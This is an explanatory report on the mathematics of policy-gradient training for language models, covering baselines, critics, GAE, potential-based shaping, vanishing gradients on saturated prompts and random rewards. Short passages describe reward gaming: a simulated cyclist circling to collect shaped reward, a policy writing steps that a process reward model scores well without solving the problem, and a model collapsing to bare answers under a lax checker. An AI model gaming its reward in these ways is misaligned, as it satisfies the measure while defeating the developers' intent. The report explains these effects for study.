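To see how, let B earn 0.7 instead of 0, and suppose the policy gives the better answer A only 1 per cent of the time. A perfect critic predicts 0.703. The changes in the log-odds of A are (worked here):

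| | No baseline | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| After B, 99 times in 100 | −0.007 | +0.00003 |
| After A, once in 100 | +0.99 | +0.294 |
| Average | +0.00297 | +0.00297 |

Without a baseline, 99 steps out of 100 make the worse answer, B, slightly more likely, because its reward of 0.7 is positive. Only the occasional sample of the better answer, A, corrects this, and each B makes the next A a little less likely. With a perfect critic, B's reward is just below the predicted value, so every step makes A more likely.

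Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect in a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Their bandit had three actions, with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the best action with a probability of about 0.6 per cent, the second-best with 12 per cent and the worst with 88 per cent (calculated here from their starting weights). They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how strongly the weights affect the policy's probabilities. In this problem, the rescaling divides the advantage by the probability of the chosen action, so a rare action can cause a very large change.

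To rule out variance as an explanation, Chung and colleagues calculated the minimum-variance baseline at every step and then added or subtracted 0.5. Variance depends on the squared distance from that baseline, so the two altered baselines have equal variance. The team ran each version 15 times. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one action, which in some runs was the second-best. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best action, though some took longer. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the wrong action. The value baseline, which a perfect critic would supply, led to the best action.

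Chung and colleagues call the effect of a low baseline "committal". Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the update strengthens whatever the policy has just done, good or bad. With a high baseline, most rewards fall short and the policy keeps trying other actions. They explain that the value tends to fall on the cautious side because the direction vector usually becomes smaller for well-rewarded actions as training proceeds, which puts the value above the least noisy baseline. This happens in the two-answer example once p exceeds 0.5, since the value, p, is then greater than the least noisy baseline, 1 − p.

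The theorems apply directly to the two-answer example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and the natural gradient. If the baseline is fixed below 0, the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse answer for ever. In simulations with a baseline of −1, 5 to 22 per cent of 100 runs ended at the worse answer, with more failures at larger learning rates. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, because sampling either answer then moves the policy towards A, the better answer.

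They prove a sharper result for baselines at a constant distance from the minimum-variance baseline. If the baseline is more than 1 below it, the policy can converge to the worse action. If the baseline is less than 1 away in either direction, the policy converges to the better action. The guarantee is weaker for baselines 1 or more above, but they prove a risk of converging to the worse action only for low baselines. Baselines 1.5 above and 1.5 below the minimum-variance baseline give the same variance, so variance can't explain the difference.

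For three actions, they prove that the least noisy baseline can lead to a worse final policy than a noisier one. Their successful baseline lies between the second-best and best rewards, which are 0.7 and 1 in the bandit above. Only the best action then has a positive advantage, and every update increases its probability.

Another theorem in the same paper supports the view that the trouble arises because the policy collects its own data. If a separate sampling rule keeps trying every action often enough, and the algorithm corrects for the difference between that rule's action probabilities and the policy's, the policy converges to the best action under any bounded baseline.

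The effect also appeared in a task with several steps. Chung and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the nearer rooms and one worth 1 in the farthest. Over 50 runs, the agent's choices became less varied sooner with lower baselines. With a baseline 1 below the one that gives the least noisy updates, the agent got stuck in behaviour that reached no goal. It usually earned more with higher baselines, although it never quite settled on the best route. The researchers calculated the values of actions exactly, so they did not test the effect of errors in a learned critic.

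### Why the value baseline is less aggressive

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, asked what the value baseline contributes, if not noise reduction. They used the natural policy gradient, with a separate adjustable weight for each action. When every action earns a positive reward and there is no baseline, the policy has a positive probability of never converging on the best action. They prove that with the true value as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, the policy converges on the best action with probability 1. After t updates, its expected shortfall from the best possible reward is proportional to 1/t.

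The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases. As the policy approaches certainty, the probability of at least one action approaches zero, and the natural gradient divides by that probability. Bounded variance therefore can't explain why one method can fail and the other can't.

Mei and colleagues instead measure how aggressive the updates are. They suppose that the policy chooses the same action at every step, and ask how quickly the total probability of all other actions falls. If it falls faster than 1/t by a power, for example as 1/t², there is a positive chance that the policy will never try anything else. If it falls no faster than 1/t, the policy is certain to try something else eventually. This is because the chances of switching at each step add up to a finite total in the first case and to infinity in the second.

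Without a baseline, each repetition adds about the same amount to the chosen action's weight, and the other probabilities fall exponentially. With the value baseline, each repetition adds less as the action becomes more likely. Once the policy chooses an action 99 per cent of the time, the expected reward is nearly that action's own reward, so the advantage is close to zero. The other probabilities then fall no faster than 1/t, which is just slow enough for the policy to keep exploring.

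The intuition from animal learning is partly right. A reward that the critic already predicts loses much of its power to strengthen an action the policy keeps repeating. But the same subtraction gives more weight to a better alternative when the policy finally samples it. Subtracting the prediction mostly removes the reinforcement an action would get merely because it was frequent and earned some reward.

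In one of the simulations, the policy chose among 20 actions, with average rewards of about 0.97 for the best and 0.95 for the second-best. The policy began by choosing the second-best 88 per cent of the time, and the rewards were extremely noisy, with the best action giving either −2.03 or 3.97. The policy stayed near the second-best for about eight million updates before moving to the best. A guarantee that the policy will eventually reach the best action is therefore of little use to a developer whose training run lasts a few thousand updates.

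### What carries over to PPO

The baseline theorem applies to neural networks as well as to small bandits, even when prompts share weights, because its proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1. But the theorem assumes that the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses, which is no longer true after the first step on a batch. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the token's new probability to its recorded one, and it clips the correction. Han and Hu show that the average update generally depends on the baseline once an algorithm limits these ratios. They add that the ratios can differ from 1 even at the first step, because the generation and training software often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

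Clipping can make the average update depend on the baseline, as the two-answer example shows. Suppose the policy gave A a probability of 0.5 when it generated the batch, and earlier steps on the batch have raised this to 0.65. The ratios are then 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Without clipping, the average change in the log-odds would be 0.2275 under any baseline. With clipping at 20 per cent, it is 0 for any baseline between 0 and 1, including a perfect critic's prediction, because both answers' probabilities have already moved as far as PPO allows. If a bad critic predicted −1, however, B would have a positive advantage. Clipping would still stop A's probability from rising further but would not stop B's from rising, so the average change would be −0.2275, towards the wrong answer (calculated for this report).

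The guarantees from Chung and from Mei transfer less directly. Both groups rely mainly on the natural policy gradient, whose updates become very large for rare actions, whereas PPO normally uses the ordinary gradient with clipping. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the better of two actions, although in their simulations it could stay near the worse one for a long time under a negative baseline. Mei and colleagues extend their theorem to tasks with many steps, but they still assume exact values and a separate weight for every action in every situation. They leave open the effect of a learned value. *CoRPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, presents Mei's result as a challenge to the usual view of baselines in large language models, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

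The effect of the advantage's sign is most likely to carry over. In PPO, as in a bandit, a critic that estimates too low gives mediocre responses a positive advantage, so the update makes them more likely. A critic that estimates too high does the opposite. Chung and colleagues expect this in any task because it follows from the form of the update, but they tested it only in small ones.

Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, tested baselines in PPO itself, with neural networks but no language model. The tasks were making a simulated two-legged robot walk and landing a simulated spacecraft. They trained ordinary PPO and a version with an extra network that learned the least noisy baseline, running each 50 times per task. In the walking task, they found no meaningful difference in noise or learning speed. In the landing task, the two versions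 were about equally noisy, but ordinary PPO learned slightly faster. A third version, with a separate baseline for each weight, had much noisier updates in the landing task but learned at a comparable rate. Noise was therefore a poor guide to learning here too, although the experiment doesn't show whether aggressiveness was the reason.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes in the weights, may matter as much as the baseline. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines tasks in which the reward drops suddenly to zero if the policy goes slightly too far. With a fixed learning rate of 0.00001, a baseline greatly reduced how often the policy went too far. At a rate ten times higher, the baseline did not prevent failed runs. It made much less difference when the optimizer adjusted its own step sizes, as optimizers for language models usually do.

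## How the critic moves credit from the reward to earlier tokens

The two-answer example treats each answer as a single action, so the critic makes one prediction, from the prompt alone. In PPO, the critic makes a new prediction at every token. By the last token, its input includes nearly everything the checker will score, so it may predict the reward exactly. If it does, the last token has a prediction error of zero, but earlier tokens may still have large errors.

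A single step can decide whether a response succeeds. *TPPO* estimates a step's effect by stopping a response at several points, having the policy finish it many times from each one, and counting the correct answers. In one mathematics problem, the success rate fell by 0.99 when the response wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. In another, it rose by 0.43 after a correct counting step. A critic has to recognize such changes from the text alone. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show a critic's estimate rising when a response finds the candidate values and again when it settles on the right one, although critics often misjudge such steps.

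### Errors that add up to the reward

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The checker gives 1 for Canberra and 0 for anything else, and there is no KL penalty. The policy always begins with "It's" and then names Canberra or Sydney with equal probability. After "Canberra", it stops nine times out of ten and earns 1; otherwise it adds "or Sydney" and earns 0. After "Sydney", it corrects itself one time in ten and earns 1; otherwise it earns 0.

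A perfect critic estimates 0.5 for the prompt and 0.5 again after "It's". Its estimate is 0.9 after "Canberra" and 1.0 after the full stop, because the policy then always ends the response. The value after the end is zero, since no more reward can arrive. The errors are as follows (worked here):

| Token | Estimate before | Reward | Estimate after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
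| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Full stop | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| End of response | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The critic fully predicts the final reward, so the end token gets no credit. Most of the credit goes to "Canberra", which largely decided the outcome, and the rest goes to the full stop, because the policy could still have made the answer wrong at that point. The credit has moved to an earlier event, much as a monkey's dopamine responses move from the juice to the light. Unlike the monkey, which did not choose the light, the policy chose "Canberra", and the prediction error makes it more likely to do so again.

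The four errors add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the first estimate. If V₁ to V₄ are the estimates before each token, the sum is:

(V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₄ − V₃) + (reward − V₄) = reward − V₁

Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel (a telescoping sum). The cancellation holds for a response of any length, as long as later rewards aren't discounted.

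Wrong estimates partway through a response can misplace credit, but they cancel when the errors are added, so they can't change the total. A bad critic might give 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0 for the same response. The errors would be +0.4, −0.7, +0.8 and 0, which still add up to 0.5, but "It's" would get credit and "Canberra" would get blame. The total is close to zero only if the critic's estimate from the prompt alone was close to the reward.

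For rewards of 0 or 1, *TPPO* derives how far an exact critic's estimate moves at each token. Each token multiplies the odds of success by its probability among successful responses divided by its probability among failed ones. In the example, "Canberra" is the second token in 90 per cent of successful responses and 10 per cent of failed ones, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1 and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. "It's" is equally common in both groups, so it leaves the estimate unchanged.

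### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO could use each token's own error as its advantage, but this relies heavily on the critic's next estimate. It could instead wait several tokens, add up any rewards that arrive, and only then ask the critic how much more to expect. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define an estimate of this kind for every waiting time k:

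k-step estimate = rewards over k tokens + critic's estimate after them − critic's estimate before the first

Because the intermediate estimates cancel, this equals the sum of the next k prediction errors. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average over all waiting times, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra token. The average simplifies to:

advantage = this token's error + λ × next error + λ² × the error after that + …

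In the Canberra response, three settings of λ give these advantages (worked here):

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| "Canberra" | 0.4 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Full stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| End of response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the estimate is 0.5 before both tokens, a λ of 1 gives "It's" as much credit as "Canberra" in a successful response, although "It's" did not change the chance of success. Over many responses, the credit for "It's" averages zero, because half of the responses that begin with it fail and give it −0.5. "Canberra" gets +0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.4, the same as when λ is 0. With an exact critic, the two settings therefore give the same average update, but individual updates are less noisy when λ is 0.

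If the critic is inaccurate, the average update can depend on λ. When λ is 1, the only estimate left in the formula is the one from before the token. It serves as a baseline, so the average update is correct however bad the critic is. When λ is below 1, the formula also uses later estimates in place of reward that has not yet arrived. These estimates affect whether a token is judged good, and the baseline theorem doesn't cover errors in them.

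For example, suppose a critic always estimates 0.5. When λ is 0, the end token gets the whole error and "Canberra" gets nothing, whether the response succeeds or fails. When λ is 1, "Canberra" still gets 0.4 on average. So when λ is 0, this critic keeps the reward from training the policy on which city to name, because its estimate after "Canberra" is too low. If the estimate rose at "Canberra", that token would get credit even when λ is 0.

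Schulman and colleagues consider bias, an error in the average update, more harmful than noise. More data reduces noise, but a biased update can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

### Settings for language models

The choice of λ is important for long responses. *VAPO* (ByteDance, 2025) points out that with λ at 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of about 0.006, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The early tokens would learn almost entirely from the critic's estimates.

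One solution is to set λ to 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) did this with plain PPO and no KL penalty, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and *TPPO* uses the same setting in its main experiments. *VAPO* instead brings λ closer to 1 as the response gets longer:

λ = 1 − 1 ÷ (α × response length)

The constant α determines how much the policy relies on the critic. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) calculate that the actual outcome keeps a weight of about 0.14 at the first token of a long response when α is 0.5, and 0.51 when α is 1.5. Shen, Cheng and colleagues use 1.5 in models of up to 397 billion parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), which allows responses of up to 126,976 tokens, uses a different formula designed to keep the weight at 0.5 for every length. These two projects therefore give the actual outcome about half the weight at the first token.

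These settings apply to the policy's update. *VAPO*, *S3AC* and *Limite 1B* all train the critic with a λ of 1, so they fit every estimate to the reward the response actually earned. With a lower λ, the critic would learn partly from its own later estimates, and little of the final reward would reach the early ones.

Wei and colleagues tested how much reliance on the critic is useful by comparing PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better with batches of 1,024 or more responses when α was 0.1, which leaves the outcome a weight of only about 0.00005 at the first token. When α was 0.5 or 1.5, the two methods tied at the largest batch size, 4,096. This fits their explanation that larger batches average out noise but not the bias from an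 imperfect critic.

The methods also tied at the largest batch size in long tasks at a computer terminal, but the group trained only one model per setting there. Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. This still meets the condition for a baseline, because the reference answer doesn't depend on which token the policy samples. But the extra information may have made these critics better than those in ordinary PPO.

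### When a token's error equals its advantage

When a language model writes plain text, the next context is the previous context plus the chosen token. The value after the token is therefore the average reward for choosing it. Subtracting the value before the token gives the token's advantage, so an exact critic's prediction error equals the advantage. *TPPO* proves this for every token before the last. Schulman and colleagues prove a weaker result for environments in general, where an exact critic's error equals the advantage only on average over what might happen next.

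The weaker result applies to language models that use tools. Suppose the policy writes a search query when the expected reward is 0.5. The search is equally likely to return a helpful page, which raises the value to 1.0, or a useless one, which lowers it to 0.2. Writing the query is worth 0.6 on average, so its advantage is +0.1. But the error measured from before the query to after the result is either +0.5 or −0.3 (this report's calculation). The policy wrote the same query in both cases, so the difference comes only from which page the search happened to return.

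An extra critic estimate between the query and the result would separate the query's own credit from the luck in the result. The query would get +0.1, and the result would get +0.4 or −0.4. The policy didn't write the result, so the result's tokens shouldn't contribute to the policy's update. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "skip observation GAE" to handle tool outputs. If a calculation skips from the query to the policy's next words, the query's credit still includes the luck in the result.

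Tools don't always add randomness. A calculator gives the same result for the same input, so an exact critic's estimate would already account for that result. A learned critic's estimate might still change when the result arrives, because the critic would have to do the calculation itself to predict it.

Noisy graders cause a similar problem at the end of a response. If a grader accepts a correct answer only nine times out of ten, an exact critic predicts 0.9 just before the last token. The error there is +0.1 or −0.9, although the last token had nothing to do with the grader's decision. This noise reaches only the last token when λ is 0 and every token in the response when λ is 1. It averages to zero, but a more accurate critic can't remove it.

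### Redistributing reward without changing the goal

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, to help a learner when the final reward is rare. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist rewarded for approaching a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each approach.

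Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. They assign a number, called a potential, to every situation, and reward the learner for changes in it:

extra reward = γ × potential after − potential before

When γ is 1, riding in a circle earns no extra reward, because the cyclist loses as much potential on the way out as it gains on the way back. For a language model, the extra rewards over a whole response also telescope. If the potential after the end is zero, they add up to minus the potential of the prompt. This changes the total for every response to the prompt by the same amount, so the best response remains the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task.

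Schulman and colleagues show that a prediction error is a shaped reward, with the critic's estimate as the potential. Shaping subtracts the same amount, the potential of the current situation, from the expected reward for each possible choice, so the advantages don't change. If the critic is exact, the expected sum of future errors is zero at every point in the response, whether counted from the prompt about Australia, from "It's" or from "Canberra". But "Canberra" still has an advantage of +0.4 and "Sydney" one of −0.4, and the policy learns from these advantages.

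The theorem concerns which policy is best, but shaping can still change how quickly a learner finds it. Ng and colleagues report that well-chosen potentials can shorten learning substantially. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this for learners that store an estimated value for each action. Shaping gives such a learner the same updates as adding the potential to its initial values. Shaping therefore acts like prior knowledge about which situations are promising.

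*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts critics with process reward models, separate networks that score each reasoning step. A policy can exploit such a network by writing steps that score well without helping to solve the problem. With an exact critic, a redundant step leaves the value estimate unchanged and gets no credit. Shan and colleagues argue that even imperfect value estimates are resistant to this kind of exploitation because they don't change the average objective.

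This is true when λ is 1, but only approximately true at lower settings. Suppose a confident phrase raises the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 without improving the chance of success. The phrase gets an average advantage of zero when λ is 1, but +0.3 every time when λ is 0, so in the second case the policy would learn to use it more often. A later token gets a negative advantage when the estimate falls again (calculated for this report). Unlike a fixed process reward model, however, the critic keeps training on actual rewards, so it should eventually stop overestimating responses that contain the phrase.

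## What happens when every response earns the same reward

If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, an exact critic gives every token an advantage of zero, and the average update is zero under any baseline. But real rewards are seldom exactly equal. A policy may fail once in a thousand attempts, or a reward model may give many poor answers slightly different scores. How much the policy can learn from such a prompt depends on how fast the update shrinks as the rewards become more alike.

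### A limit on the average update

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's average update is small whenever the reward varies little across the policy's own responses. For rewards between −1 and 1, the size of the update can't exceed:

6 × response length × sensitivity × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

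The sensitivity is the largest effect that a small change in the weights can have on the scores from which the network computes its next-token probabilities. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so it is just as tight when every response is bad as when every response is good.

The proof separates the responses by how far their rewards lie from the average:

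1. Choose a cut-off distance c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses whose rewards lie further than c from the average have a combined probability of at most SD²/c². Because they are rare, they add at most 4 × length × sensitivity × SD²/c² to the update.
2. Treat those rare responses as if they had earned the average. All rewards now lie within c of it, so the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, as they do for a constant baseline. They leave at most 2 × length × sensitivity × c.
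3. Set c to SD^(2/3). Both parts then shrink at the same rate, and their sum is the limit above.

The exponent 2/3 comes from this method of proof. A shorter proof, worked here, gives a tighter limit. Subtracting the average reward from each reward leaves the average update unchanged, and each response then contributes at most 2 × length × sensitivity × the distance of its reward from the average. The mean distance is never more than the standard deviation (SD), so the limit becomes 2 × length × sensitivity × SD. Even this can be far above the true value. In the original two-answer example at p = 0.99, the SD is about 0.1. The actual average update is 0.0099, while the shorter proof gives a limit of 0.2 and the published limit is 1.3.

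Researchers already knew that updates vanish when a policy is almost certain of one response. The newer result also covers policies that spread their probability over thousands of responses that all earn about the same reward. This is more common in language models because they can word the same poor answer in many ways.

The same limit applies to PPO. Razin and colleagues treat the whole response as one action and subtract the exact value from its reward. They show that clipping can change the average update only in proportion to the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. That distance is zero at the first gradient step on each batch and usually stays small afterwards.

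Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, does not enlarge one prompt's tiny gradient relative to the others in its batch. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, but only after adding up the gradients from the whole batch. If one prompt contributes 1 to a weight's gradient and another contributes 0.001, the second still accounts for about a thousandth of the step. Raising the learning rate also leaves this proportion unchanged.

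### Experiments with poor but uniform responses

Razin and colleagues tested two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, there were many prompts for which the model's responses all earned nearly the same reward before training, even though that reward was low. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering, and its continuations all scored about equally badly.

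PPO changed the average reward less on these prompts than on others. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward correlated at 0.48 with the size of the change in average reward. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the correlation was only 0.05. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, it was 0.72 for both methods, because most prompts with little variation in reward already earned high rewards and had little room to improve.

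These correlations might only reflect poor sampling, since a policy that never writes a good answer can't learn from one. To rule this out, the group used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the average update exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they gave a reward of 1 to a single label and −1 to all the others. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among the original ones, so nearly everything the network chose earned −1. Even with exact updates, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. Reinforcement learning also failed in a variant where the initial rewards were fairly high but nearly equal.

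In the two-answer example, supervised training on answer A raises its log-odds by 1 − p, while reinforcement learning raises them by p(1 − p) on average. If the policy gives A once in a thousand attempts, the increases are 0.999 and about 0.001 (calculated here). Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that reinforcement learning takes time that grows at least as fast as 1/SD² to make the correct label the most likely one. The time supervised training takes grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/SD.

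On NarrativeQA, ordinary PPO reached an average training reward of 0.101, and the usual remedies (higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied responses) all gave lower rewards. PPO reached 0.537 when a phase of supervised fine-tuning came first. In some datasets, a smaller supervised phase, with 1 per cent of the labelled prompts and 40 per cent of the training steps, led to 96 per cent of the later reward achieved with the full phase.

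### Saturated prompts under GRPO and PPO

The 2023 experiments covered prompts on which small models did uniformly badly. As models improved, developers had the same problem with saturated prompts, where nearly every response is right.

When every response in a group earns the same reward, GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, set the advantages to zero in that case. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on baselines that draw on past rewards, adds a small constant to the denominator and proves that the advantages are zero whatever the shared reward is, so a group in which every response fails also produces no update.

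In PPO, the advantages are exactly zero only if the critic predicts the reward exactly. If every response to a prompt earns a reward of 1 but the critic predicts 0.9, each response gets an advantage of +0.1, although the resulting gradients cancel on average.

When a group does contain a failure, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the update. *SPPO* (2026) derives the advantages for large groups with rewards of 1 and 0:

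advantage of a success = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.8, these are the +0.5 and −2 of the earlier example. To get the average update in the two-answer example, multiply each advantage by its probability and its direction:

p × √((1 − p)/p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) × p = √(p(1 − p))

The division has turned p(1 − p) into its square root, which falls much more slowly as p approaches 1. In smaller groups the benefit is limited, because most groups contain no failure at all (worked here, with changes in the log-odds of A):

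| p | Perfect critic, no division | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.029 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0030 |

With groups of ten and p close to 1, the division only makes the average update about three times larger. The update still shrinks in proportion to the failure rate.

### Recovering a signal from solved problems

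Wrong answers to a saturated prompt are still possible, but the policy rarely produces them in ordinary sampling. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make them more frequent by starting the policy partway through a failed attempt. They cut off a rare wrong response at nine different points and measure how often the policy recovers from each. The new prompt is the question followed by the partial response with a success rate closest to 50 per cent. If the policy solves the original question 95 per cent of the time, 16 responses contain 0.8 failures on average, compared with about eight from the new prompt.

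The group tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model answered 2,455 problems correctly in all 128 attempts, which left no failure to work with. It failed between one and seven times on another 2,147, and these supplied the new prompts. The average accuracy on five mathematics tests was as follows:

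| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All MATH training problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 saturated problems, unchanged | 40.7% |
| The same problems, started from failed attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The model learned almost nothing from the questions in their original form, but once failures became common, the same questions were about as useful as new ones. The method does not need a target of exactly 50 per cent, since targets of 25 and 75 per cent gave 44.2 and 43.9. A second round with fresh failures brought further gains. A drawback was that the trained models became slightly more likely to abandon reasoning that had started correctly. Adding the unsaturated MATH problems to the new prompts also lowered the average to 42.3 per cent, so adding more problems with varied rewards doesn't always help.

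Liu and colleagues change the reward rather than the prompt. In the second stage of their training, wrong responses earn 0, and correct ones earn more if a separate language model judges more of their steps useful and fewer redundant or mistaken, so correct responses can earn different rewards. On one set of training problems, this stage cut the average response from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens and barely changed accuracy, from 65.9 to 66.4 per cent. The policy learned from problems it could already solve, but it learned to reason more concisely, which the original reward did not encourage.

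A few correct samples don't prove that a prompt is saturated. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) classes a problem as easy if the model solves it in all eight attempts. A model with a 90 per cent success rate would do that 43 per cent of the time (our calculation). Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the easy problems raised its average score on five tests from 30.9 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent for the full training set. This gain doesn't contradict the result from Kim and colleagues, because they set a much stricter threshold.

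### What still changes the weights

A reward with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update, but other parts of the training loop can still change the policy.

The KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In the common form of GRPO, it is a separate term in the loss, so it remains when every advantage is zero. Suppose A and B earn the same reward, the policy's probability of A has risen from 0.5 at the reference model to 0.9, and β is 0.001. The penalty then lowers the log-odds of A by about 0.0002 per step, before multiplying by the learning rate (calculated for this report). This pull is weak, but the equal rewards do not offset it. The pull is zero at the reference model, so the penalty can only undo earlier changes. Runs without the penalty, such as those in *LEEPS* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, do not have this pull.

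An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. With two answers, it has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives each answer half the time. It therefore weakens a strong preference for A even if that preference came from an earlier reward.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data. Its effect is usually tiny in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the weights by about 0.001 per cent (calculated for this report). Weight decay moves the weights towards zero, not towards the reference model.

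Training the critic can also alter the policy, but only if the two networks share layers. Reducing the critic's prediction error then changes features that the policy uses to choose tokens. On a saturated prompt, this effect fades as the critic learns to predict full reward.

Updates from other prompts are probably the most important of these influences, because all prompts share the same weights. The study of sample difficulty trained a model repeatedly on a single mathematics problem, then tested it on others. Ten runs, each with a different easy problem, raised its score on Minerva Math from 16.2 per cent to between 22.8 and 25.7. The model initially solved these easy problems 70 to 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't saturated. Training on one hard problem lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. The checker rewarded a bare final answer with no reasoning, and the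 average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps.

In three further runs, the model never solved its training problem, and the recorded reward stayed at zero. With no differences in reward and no other prompts in the batch, the model hardly changed. Its MATH-500 score was 64.0 per cent before training and 62.8, 63.6 and 64.0 per cent after the three runs.

A larger experiment in the same paper supports this. The researchers sampled 512 responses to each MATH problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the 190 problems on which the responses were either all correct or all wrong. They trained the model on this set, called Zero-Variance MATH, using GRPO and a KL penalty with the default β of 0.001. The advantages vanished, and the KL term dominated the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* concludes that such problems mainly hold the policy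 near the reference model. An optimizer like Adam may strengthen this effect. It can't selectively amplify one prompt's weak gradient in a batch where others are strong, but when the whole batch has a tiny gradient, it can turn even a weak KL pull into steps of ordinary size.

The experiment mixes solved and unsolved problems, so it doesn't show whether the policy behaves differently on the two. Even 512 identical results don't rule out the other outcome. By this report's calculation, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

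In ordinary training, saturated prompts share batches with unsaturated ones, whose updates may disturb an answer the policy had mastered. If wrong answers then become more frequent, the rewards for that prompt differ again, and training pushes the policy back towards the right answer. Keeping a saturated prompt in the training data can therefore preserve a behaviour, even when the policy appears to learn nothing from it.

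### Random rewards and clipping

Clipping can also change a model when the reward carries no useful information. It matters when individual rewards vary but every response earns the same on average, as with coin flips. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points. The score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers, and 13.8 with rewards for format alone. The format and incorrect-answer rewards still distinguish between responses, so only the random reward tests whether a model can improve when the reward does not.

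Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. With a limit of 20 per cent on relative change, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before training stops pushing it up, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tended to do. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code, which it did not run, on 65 per cent of problems before training and on more than 90 per cent afterwards, whatever the quality of the reward. Its accuracy rose along with its use of code.

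If this explanation is right, random rewards should help only models that already have a useful habit to strengthen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. It also notes that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

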